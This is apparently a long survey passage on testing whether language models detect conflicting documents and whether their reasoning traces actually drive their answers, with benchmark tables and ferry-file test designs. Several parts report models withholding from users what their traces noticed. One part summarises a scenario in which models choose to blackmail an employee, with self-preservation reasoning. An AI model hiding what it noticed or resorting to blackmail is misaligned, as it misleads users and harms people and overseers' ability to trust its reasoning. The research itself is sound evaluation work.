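A user who asks for a check tells the model what to look for. If the user asks only for a number, the model has to compare the totals, decide that the difference matters, and mention it unprompted. It can fail at any of these steps, and the number alone doesn't show which. Success on the check shows only that the model can find the contradiction once someone has suggested there may be one.

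### Tax cases with an added contradiction

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, asked for both an answer and a check on the same inputs. They took 91 short descriptions of American taxpayers, each with a known tax bill. They made 78 versions that lacked a number needed for the calculation, such as an income, and 108 versions with an extra sentence that contradicted a fact about marriage, filing status or dependants.

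In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob earned nothing, and the couple filed separately, so Alice owes $6,621 in tax. The contradictory version adds that Alice and Bob filed jointly in 2017. GPT-5 mini gave $6,621 for both versions, and abstained when the text said only that Alice "had income". When the researchers asked it to check the contradictory version, it reported the contradiction and identified the two conflicting statements.

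For the solving request, each model received the tax law, the case and the question, and returned either a dollar amount or "null" if the facts did not determine the answer. An amount within 10% of the right one counted as correct. For the checking request, each model received the same text and returned the label "none", "missing" or "contradiction". The researchers ran everything three times. The table gives average percentages, except in the last column.

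| Model | Solving: correct on clean cases | Solving: abstains on contradictions | Solving: gives the clean-case answer despite a contradiction | Checking: flags contradictions | Checking: flags clean cases as contradictory | Accuracy lost by adding the check (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 1.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 14.8 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
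| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 4.6 | 76.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 7.4 | 22.5 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 77.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

The four models with high accuracy on clean cases all reasoned before answering. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in their default settings, without thinking, and the number-only format left them little room for arithmetic. This may explain part of their low scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on many contradictions, but it also abstained on 16.5% of the clean cases, so many of its abstentions probably came from general uncertainty.

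The high-accuracy models abstained much more often when a fact was missing, in 27% to 92% of cases. Sadowski and Chudziak also point out that no model gave the clean-case answer in more than 1.3% of those cases. This is weak evidence of caution, because a model that doesn't know Alice's income can hardly get her tax right to within 10%. The abstention rates are a better comparison, but the missing facts were all numbers, while the contradictory ones were categories such as "married", so the type of fact may explain part of the difference.

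A simple safeguard is to make both requests about every case and replace the answer with "null" whenever the check returns "contradiction". This raised abstention on contradictory cases to between 71% and 83% for all six models, but lowered accuracy on clean cases by up to 5.1 points (last column). Solving each case three times and abstaining when the answers differed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. This comparison puts repeated solving at a slight disadvantage, because four of the models ran at temperature 0, where repeated answers differ less.

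The check's usefulness depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real cases contain one. At GPT-5 mini's rates, the check would flag about 39 of these and 52 of the 950 clean cases, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged none of the 91 clean test cases, so it would be the better choice here even if it missed a few more contradictions.

Some of the missed contradictions were arguably not contradictions. The four high-accuracy models flagged 95% to 97% of conflicts about filing status and 78% to 83% of those about marriage, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. A person can have a child and no dependants, because a child counts as a dependant only if it meets conditions on age, residence and support. Without the 21 cases about dependants, the four models' detection rates rise to between 86% and 89%.

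The check was also much stricter than the solving request. When asked to check, the six models labelled an average of 80% of the clean cases "missing", usually because the description left out something a careful accountant would want to know, such as a taxpayer's age. A system that abstained on this label too would refuse most of the cases that the high-accuracy models solve correctly.

### What a single number hides

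Nothing in the contradictory cases shows how Alice and Bob filed, so no single figure has enough support. But a model that gave a figure may have noticed both statements, decided that one was a slip and calculated from the other. The researchers couldn't tell, because they saw only a number or "null" and no reasoning traces.

The results give some support to this possibility. The four high-accuracy models gave a number other than the clean-case answer in 19% to 32% of runs on contradictory cases, compared with error rates of 3% to 11% on clean cases. The added sentence therefore seems to have changed some answers, which it could not do if the models had skipped it.

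The wording of the requests may also matter. The solving prompt allowed "null" when the facts did not determine the answer, which a model could take to mean only that facts were missing. The checking prompt listed "contradiction" as a possible reply. A simple control would add "Return null if the facts contradict each other" to the solving prompt. If models then abstained about as often as they reported contradictions in the check, they had mostly lacked an instruction. If abstention stayed near zero, solving probably drew their attention away from the conflict.

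Three further additions would help to separate a model that misses the contradiction from one that notices it and makes a choice:

- A free-text field beside the number. If the model writes that it assumed separate filing because the facts conflict, it noticed, and the original format hid this. The field needs a neutral name such as "comments", since a field called "problems" would itself be a request to check.
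- The reasoning trace. A remark about the two statements before the calculation shows that the model noticed them, although a trace without such a remark doesn't prove that it didn't.
- Decisive evidence. The author adds a copy of the tax return that Alice actually filed, marked "separately" in one version and "jointly" in another. A model that follows the return in both versions is using the evidence. A model that gives $6,621 both times is not, whether or not it noticed the conflict.

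Other studies have tested similar conditions on different tasks. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested the effect of the answer format. AI agents were given 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, along with data files from which the evidence for the right answer had been removed. In one run, the agent noted that a gene was not in the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 reported in 35% of the runs with evidence removed that the question could not be answered from the data. In 84% of the runs where they reported this, they still gave the original answer.

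When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents' score for answers without evidence fell by more than half, and their accuracy on the intact data did not change. The forced choice had therefore hidden much of the agents' ability to detect missing evidence. The tax models could abstain, so a forced choice cannot explain all of their behaviour.

In another test, similar to the comparison of ferry versions A and D, Zhang and Li reversed the evidence in the files so that it supported a different option. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in only 61% of runs. The agents could answer 83% of the questions without any data, so memory was a likely cause of the other answers. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. An agent may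 therefore notice that something is wrong with the data and still answer from memory.

The gap between solving and checking remains when models reply in free text. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that varied document position) tested models on 1,200 mathematics problems with inserted flaws. Half the flaws were contradictions between statements in the problem, and half were mistakes in a partly worked solution. The models received each problem once as it stood and once with an instruction to check for errors, and another model judged whether each reply identified the flaw.

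| Model | Reports the flaw unasked (%) | Reports the flaw when told to check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 24.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 35.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 20.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 26.8 | 57.2 |

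o4-mini was the least likely of the 15 models to mention a flaw unasked and among the best at finding one when told to look. A tester who made only one of the two requests would have put it at the wrong end of the ranking. In the Qwen3 models, thinking raised unasked reports by 6 to 11 points and left the other figure almost unchanged. It seems to have made these models more likely to look for flaws or to mention them, without making them better at finding flaws on request.

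Sometimes a model identifies a contradiction in its reasoning trace but leaves it out of its answer. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the text also says that she used 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction in its trace, ignored the fraction, and gave the user a total based on 182 yards without mentioning the discrepancy. This is only one trace, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

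Conflicting instructions produce a similar pattern. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models had to answer as two incompatible personas at once. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models called them incompatible in 33% of replies and mentioned some tension in another 63%. When given an ordinary task, they stated the incompatibility in 7% of replies, mentioned a tension in 43%, and mentioned neither in 50%. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether a vague remark about tension counts as flagging the conflict.

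In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether models notice during their reasoning that a problem has no solution. They gave five open-weight reasoning models mathematics problems with a missing necessary condition or some other defect, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so for only 16.9% of the problems and Qwen3-14B for 54.2%. The researchers then interrupted the reasoning in failed runs and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had originally repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at one or more interruptions.

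Each interruption adds a prompt, and a model given many chances to give up will sometimes do so by accident. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked the models to explain what was wrong with the problem. The explanations were often correct, although the question itself implies that something is wrong. Better evidence comes from their remedy, which monitors the hidden states for signs that a problem is unanswerable and then steers the model towards abstaining. It raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention from 16.9% to 60.9% and lowered its accuracy on sound problems by only about one point. Without a usable signal in the hidden states, the remedy should have caused many more refusals on sound problems.

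### Reasoning training and the willingness to abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of whether models decline to answer when they should, combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false assumption, depend on personal taste or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information. For example, a user asks what dose to give a dog and states the prescription in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. None of the benchmark's six categories covers sources that contradict each other.

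Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured how often models abstained on unanswerable questions, counting a caveat or a request for more information as abstaining. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps most.

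Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions. It abstained about as often as before on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort levels were mixed. The reasoning traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is because training rewards definite correct answers and gives a model little reason to abstain. Both kinds of model abstained more often when given an instruction describing when to do so.

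These findings do not transfer directly to document conflict, because a model with a missing fact must invent something to reach an answer, while a model with two conflicting facts can calculate from either. On contradictory logic puzzles, the reasoning models tested by Islam and colleagues abstained more often than the instruction-tuned ones, and thinking made the Qwen3 models more likely to report flawed premises. Sadowski and Chudziak consider their tax results consistent with *AbstentionBench*, but their reasoning models were also the only ones that could do the tax calculations, so they could not separate the effect of reasoning training from that of being able to do the calculations. The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models from early 2025. Finding out whether a current model's training has made it less willing to abstain on conflicting documents requires a separate test.

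### Searching a long document

A tax case is a few sentences long, so the checker has only a few facts to compare. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) tests only detection, on much longer texts. Its test, FIND, has 375 documents with a median length of about 35,000 tokens: government reports on employment, reports on bond sales, company filings, disclosures by towns and school districts, and non-fiction books. Financial experts put one inconsistency into each document and spent about two hours on each one, including review. The model has to list every inconsistency it finds, quote the conflicting passages and explain the problem.

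One item, similar to the ferry file, is a school district's table of enrolment for five groups of pupils. The groups add up to 5,208, but the total is given as 5,155. A model that finds this discrepancy has done the addition that the ferry question requires, but it has not resolved the contradiction, because the mistake could be in the total or in any of the rows.

GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61%, o3 53%, Claude Sonnet 4 39% and GPT-OSS-120B 6%. GPT-5 did much worse on longer documents, finding 87% of the inconsistencies in the employment reports, which average 10,000 tokens, but 43% in the municipal disclosures, which average 123,000. After controlling for document and inconsistency type, its score fell by 2.6 points for every additional 10,000 tokens. These models are much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the decline with length is probably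 more informative than the scores.

FIND has no documents known to be free of inconsistencies, so it cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate. Lovering and colleagues instead had people judge GPT-5's suggestions. On 25 documents from each of the five sources, about 52% of its suggestions were real inconsistencies. On 50 computational linguistics papers, two of the researchers accepted 136 of 196 suggestions (69%) as genuine problems that the papers' authors had missed. The judgements were difficult, and before discussion the two researchers agreed on only 68% of the suggestions about papers, and the financial experts on 59% of those about the other documents. Most of the accepted problems in the papers were small, and none changed a paper's conclusions.

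Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Half of the 50 papers contained an error that their authors had later corrected, and GPT-5 found 12 of those 25 errors. In a separate set of 45 financial reports, the best models found only about one in ten of the mistakes that analysts had found in long tables. According to the web page for Kensho's *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), models found several inconsistencies in late drafts of the paper, but repeated runs of several models missed a table whose columns were in the wrong order.

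### False alarms

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) shows that some models come close to reporting a contradiction in every file, which would catch all the real ones. The test uses the accounts of 43 large American companies. Models had to say whether each set of accounts was consistent. There were 43 sets without errors and 62 in which a program had changed one figure. The prompt told the models to work through a list of common accounting checks.

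In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the clean sets of accounts. Seven models flagged every clean set: MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5). Because they also flagged all 62 sets with errors, their accuracy was 62 out of 105, or 59%. A program that applied fixed accounting rules found only 52% of the errors but raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 68%, lower than the 74% of a model that flagged everything. A test of checking therefore needs a separate score for clean sets.

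Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than several that flagged everything, found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. Part of this success came from decimals that the program sometimes left when it changed the figures, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. The model pointed to these as suspicious. When Panda rounded the changed figures, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. Because there were only 43 clean sets, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

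The false alarms mostly came from correct arithmetic on incomplete information. Panda found that 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms involved real differences between the visible figures. In Cisco's accounts, for example, cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory came to $18.2 billion, while total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts left out the other assets that made up the difference. The ferry file could cause the same kind of false alarm if the route table lacks its note about covering all services.

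The prompt encouraged this mistake because its checklist implied that such subtotals should match. Panda therefore does not present the false-alarm rates as fixed properties of the models, and released a second prompt that warns against assuming a list is complete. Until someone runs the same models with both prompts, we can't tell how many of the false alarms came from the instructions. The tax study's low rate of 0% to 5.5% suggests that many of them could have, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tested in both studies. The tax study's check had a separate label for missing facts, so a model could mark a description as incomplete without calling it contradictory.

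Checkers also produce many false alarms when they have to search a long text for any conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a search for conflicting rules in a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. A plain request to find inconsistencies produced 16 reports, and reviewers confirmed none of them. A method that first extracted the rules and then compared related ones produced 221 reports, of which 3 were real. With an added step in which a model verified each candidate, the method produced 13 reports, of which 5 were real. Under the paper's definition, two rules conflict only if both could apply in the same situation and no reply could satisfy both. A tester can apply the same standard to documents by asking the checker to explain why the two statements cannot both be true. That question would also have exposed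 the weak tax cases about children and dependants.

For the ferry test, the author should therefore make the checking request about at least three files: one with the two conflicting totals, one in which all the documents agree, and one in which the totals differ only because they cover different twelve-month periods. A model is checking well if it flags only the first file. If it flags all three, it tends to report conflicts whether or not they exist, so its correct answer on the first file is little evidence that it can detect them.

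A model asked to check documents can also follow prominence cues. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models looked for 24 faults that involved out-of-date technical documents. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 and a Gemini model each caught 23, and a Claude model caught 17. When the prompt also included a damaged record presented as authoritative, GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught 9, and Gemini caught 1. None of the replies that missed a fault mentioned that the record conflicted with the texts. The models had found most of these faults without the record, so its apparent authority seems to have stopped them from using the evidence in the texts. Edits that test whether an answer follows cues, such as swapping titles or reordering documents, are therefore just as necessary when a model is asked to check.

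## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Suppose a model with thinking mode on receives version A of the ferry file, in which the routes add up to 412,000. In its trace, the model compares the annual report with the press summary, adds up the routes and concludes that the report is right. It then answers 412,000. The model may have chosen the annual report because of its title, and might have given the same answer whatever it wrote afterwards, even though the answer seems to come from the comparison.

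A short trace can mislead in the opposite direction by leaving out a contradiction that the model detected. The model may have turned to the table because its hidden states encoded two different totals, but written only the sum "148 + 139 + 125 = 412". A reader may then wrongly conclude that the model overlooked the press summary.

Comparing versions A and D shows whether the answer depends on the table, but not whether the table affects the answer through the written steps. The difference matters to anyone who reads traces to find out why a model gave an answer. Researchers have five main ways to test whether the written steps affect the answer.

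| Procedure | What the tester does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Marks whether the trace notices the conflict, compares the documents and gives the comparison as the reason for the answer | What the model wrote about the conflict |
| Cutting | Stops the trace at several points and asks for an answer at once | When the answer becomes fixed |
| Altering | Changes one step and lets the model continue | Whether the answer follows that step |
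| Resampling | Deletes the trace from one step onwards and has the model rewrite it many times | How the answers vary with what the model writes at that step |
| Comparing | Collects traces that end in opposite answers | Where the traces part |

Cutting, altering and resampling require the tester to put text into the model's trace, which usually means running a model with open weights.

### Coding what the model wrote

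For the ferry item, a coder can look for three things in the trace: a statement that the two totals differ, a check of both totals against the table, and the result of that check given as the reason for the answer. Two people should code a sample separately, without knowing which answers were right.

The reason for the answer needs its own code, because a model can mention a consideration without acting on it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined 1,741 traces about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining", which normally sound wrong. In a story that made the sentence acceptable, Claude Haiku cited the rule against such sentences in every trace but followed it in only about half.

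Coders should also check whether the answer follows from the steps. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models counted the items in long sequences. In 434 of 697 traces with wrong answers, the visible steps did not lead to the model's answer. Right answers can also fail to follow from the steps. With 198 items to count, one frontier model gave up counting at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198". If a model adds two ferry routes in its trace and then gives 412,000, it has probably taken the total from the annual report.

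A model's reply often leaves out what its reasoning trace contains. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion, and searched the traces and replies for words related to the hint. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, in both the trace and the reply in 32.4%, only in the reply in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. The share of cases with the words only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

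The 11.8% is an unreliable estimate of silent influence because a keyword search misses paraphrases, and words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any that the model would have given without it. The large gap between traces and replies is a more reliable finding, so a tester who codes only replies will miss many remarks about conflicts.

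### Cutting the trace

The tester cuts a finished trace to its first tenth and makes the model answer at once, then repeats this with the first two tenths, the first three, and so on. Version D suits this procedure because the table supports 421,000 while the annual report, which comes last, gives 412,000. If the model answers 412,000 at every cut before the addition and 421,000 at every cut after it, the addition probably changed the answer. If it answers 421,000 from the first cut onward, it did not need to write out the addition. The written addition may still have contributed in the full run, since a model can use a step it does not need.

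*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) cut traces this way in three Qwen3 models (4B, 8B and 14B) and two GPT-OSS models (20B and 120B). On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. However, the answers to 7–11% of the questions went from right to wrong.

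To test what caused the gains, the researchers also replaced each trace with other text of the same length. Across GPQA Diamond and a larger test, the real traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. Random tokens changed it by −4 to +4 points, a trace about a different question by −18 to +3, and the original tokens in shuffled order by 0 to +11. The gains therefore came from the content of the traces, and mostly from content that depended on word order.

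Where a trace is cut can also change the answer for a trivial reason. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell when the last tenth of the trace was included, because 27% of its traces contained a formatting command that pushed it towards option A. Testers should read some of the traces on either side of a sudden change before they attribute the change to reasoning.

### Altering one step in the ferry trace

Suppose the model's trace for version A contains these steps:

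1. The press summary gives 421,000 and the annual report gives 412,000.
2. The table covers all services, so its sum should settle the question.
3. 148,000 + 139,000 + 125,000 = 412,000.
4. The annual report is right.

The tester keeps steps 1 and 2, changes step 3 to "148,000 + 139,000 + 128,000 = 415,000", deletes step 4 and lets the model continue. No document contains 415,000, so a model that gives this total has almost certainly taken it from the altered step. A total of 421,000 would be a worse choice because the model could also have copied it from the press summary.

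| How the model continues | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It answers 415,000 | The answer came from the written sum |
| It points out that the third route is 125,000 and answers 412,000 | It went back to the table and repaired the step |
| It answers 412,000 without mentioning the altered sum | It added the routes without writing the sum, or copied the annual report |
| It answers 421,000 | The mismatch unsettled it, and it fell back on the press summary |

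If the model ignores the altered sum, the tester can put the same altered trace into version D. A model that does its own addition will now answer 421,000, while one that copies the annual report will still answer 412,000.

One continuation proves little, so the tester should sample many from both the original and the altered trace. If the model answers 415,000 in 30 of 50 continuations of the altered trace and in none of 50 continuations of the original, the altered sum determined the answer in about 60% of the altered trace's continuations. As a control, the tester should make a similar change to an irrelevant number in the trace.

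A model that reasons well can still produce a low percentage. If it corrects the altered sum from the table, it does what its users want, even though its answer does not follow the altered step. Testers should therefore count corrections separately from cases where the model silently ignores the error, but the two are hard to classify reliably. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered steps in traces by Gemma 2 9B and two other small models, and had a language model classify the continuations. Among continuations that did not follow the error, the share classed as silently ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the classifier's instructions. In contrast, two people agreed on all 500 sampled cases about whether the model had followed the error. Version D avoids some of this difficulty because the answer itself shows whether the model added or copied.

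Editing the text can also exaggerate a step's role, since the model may simply reread the edited text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, measured this with chains of invented facts that a model had to look up in the prompt. When they changed the text of one step, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases. When they kept the text and replaced only the hidden states at that step with those from another version of the problem, it did so in 76.9% of cases. Replacing hidden states at a random place produced the predicted answer in 11.3%. Most of the written steps therefore affected the answer, though fewer than the text edits suggested.

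### Steps with little effect

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported that 30% to 60% of the steps in some models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half the steps hardly hurt performance. The figures come from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (not the team that made ConflictQA). Their True-Thinking Score for a step s is

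TTS(s) = ½ (|E_intact| + |E_altered|).

E_intact and E_altered each measure how much the probability of the model's original answer drops when the numbers in step s are changed slightly. E_intact is computed with the earlier steps as the model wrote them, and E_altered with their numbers changed too, which shows whether step s can lead to the answer without them.

The researchers called a step decorative if its score was at most 0.005, or half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

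These results depend on which half of a trace is removed. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring steps, and performance dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones instead. The score also misses some useful steps, because it measures the model's answer immediately after each step. Step 2 of the ferry trace, the decision to add up the table, would probably score low because the model hasn't done the addition yet.

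All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially on smaller open models, may not hold for the newest products. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the weakness that one well-known critical study reported. But that study was about failures on hard puzzles, so his remark doesn't show that the newest models write fewer reasoning steps that have no effect on the answer.

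### Traces that contradict the documents

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* comes closest to testing reasoning traces on conflicting documents. Models wrote a trace from one version of the documents, then had to answer with that trace and the other version in the prompt. In the ferry test, this would mean pairing a version A trace, which concludes 412,000, with the version D file, which supports 421,000.

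The models answered in two ways. In one, the model continued directly from the trace as its own thinking and had to give a short answer at once. In the other, it received the trace and the documents in a new request, with thinking off. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the documents on two sets of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA, continued | HotpotQA, new request | MuSiQue, continued | MuSiQue, new request |
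|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.0 | 78.0 | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 10.7 | 40.7 |

When the trace and documents agreed, removing the trace lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both arrangements. Deleting traces would therefore not have revealed that models mostly followed an outdated trace in one arrangement and the documents in the other. For two of the three models, the order of the material explains most of this difference, because the documents came last in the new request. Letting the models reason again corrected most of the conflicts, but telling them to verify the trace did not.

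For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, most of a reasoning trace's value lay in its last line. Keeping only that line lowered accuracy by at most two points compared with keeping the full trace. Earlier steps may still matter a great deal, because they lead the model to write that line.

Inserted reasoning can also override a model's usual answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein and the other expected items appeared in over 99% of ordinary replies. The researchers then inserted a thought such as "I should avoid Einstein" and gave either a mild or an outrageous reason for it. With the outrageous reason, the expected item remained in 26.4% of DeepSeek-R1's lists, 8.1% of Qwen3-235B's and 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's.

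When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in only 5.1%, 17.9% and 1.0% of replies, respectively. They gave the mild reason more often, in 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. These rates probably understate disclosure, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers seem to have asked after every run, even when the item was still on the list. Even so, asking a model afterwards why it chose 412,000 is a poor substitute for testing its trace. The experiment does not show that models follow their own comparisons as closely as they followed the inserted thought, because that thought was an instruction and the original question had no right answer to check it against.

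### Resampling from a step

A model might never write the sentences that researchers insert into its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore had models rewrite their own traces from a chosen sentence onwards, usually 100 times, and compared the answers when the sentence's meaning was present and when it was absent. They tested four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, in an invented scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on the outcome, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced had much larger effects.

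Deleting a step once is often not enough, because the model may write it again later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had more effect. In the ferry trace, a tester could compare continuations that use the table with those that never return to it. If both groups reach 421,000 equally often in version D, the written addition did not lead to that answer.

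Resampling can also reveal the influence of a cue that the trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they selected a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices in the trace. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

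This method would suit the order cue in the ferry file. The tester could take the opening of a trace written for a file with the press summary last and use it to start the trace for a file with the summary first. If the model then gives 421,000 more often than with an opening written for that file, the document order influenced the answer through the trace.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled the reasoning of two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and found that sentences about plans or uncertainty changed the later answers more than calculations and recalled facts did. A tester with time to resample from only a few places should therefore include the point where the model decides to use the table.

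### Traces that end in opposite answers

If reasoning determines the answer, reasoning traces that end in opposite answers should presumably differ. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) examined this with 200 factual questions, each paired with a document that gave a wrong answer. It tested GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both with and without thinking, for a total of eight configurations. One prompt presented the document as a source that disagreed with the model's earlier answer. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

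In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the two explanations and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 when they point in the same direction. It averaged 0.784 for explanations with opposite answers, which is 96% of the 0.817 average for explanations with the same answer. Explanations of unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

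In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to name the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. In both explanations, the model described him as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it partly accepted the document in one and rejected it in the other.

The reasoning could still have had an effect despite the 96% figure, because this measure mostly reflects what a text is about, and two explanations about Seki will contain the same facts. The phrases that Jeripity Venkata removed may also have included the stated reason for trusting or rejecting the document. Even perfect reasoning about ferry versions A and D would produce two almost identical traces, with a different third number, a different sum and the opposite conclusion.

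The sample was also small, at 3 to 13 pairs per model, and the two prompts may have caused the opposite answers. Only GPT-4o's explanations became reliably less similar when its answer changed. Most important here, the study tested memory conflicts, so the models had no second document to compare with the first.

A tester using the ferry example could avoid some of these problems by running the model on one file many times with the same prompt. If some runs give 412,000 and others 421,000, the tester can find the first step where two traces differ in substance, for example where one uses the table and the other doesn't, and resample from there.

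### Computation that leaves no text

A model may detect a conflict without writing about it. Yang and colleagues used classifiers, known as probes, to separate conflicting from consistent inputs in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes detected conflicts over dates and shared names in earlier layers than they did misinformation and conflicts of inference.

The researchers also found that hidden states favour the first document. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for each document alone and for all the documents together. If the model had drawn on all of them equally, the combined state c should have been close to μ, the average of the single-document states. Instead, it leaned towards the first document in every layer. To counter this, they calculated a direction

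u = (μ̄ − c̄) / ‖μ̄ − c̄‖,

where the bars mark averages over a fifth of the items and the denominator scales u to length 1. They then added u to the hidden states while the model answered the remaining items. This is called steering. For comparison, they also tried an existing method that makes a model rely more on the supplied text in general. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and type of conflict | No steering | Steering towards the text in general | Steering towards the average |
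|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, inferential | 24.8 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misinformation | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporal | 19.5 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, inferential | 35.7 | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, misinformation | 51.8 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, temporal | 63.2 | 65.5 | 64.1 |

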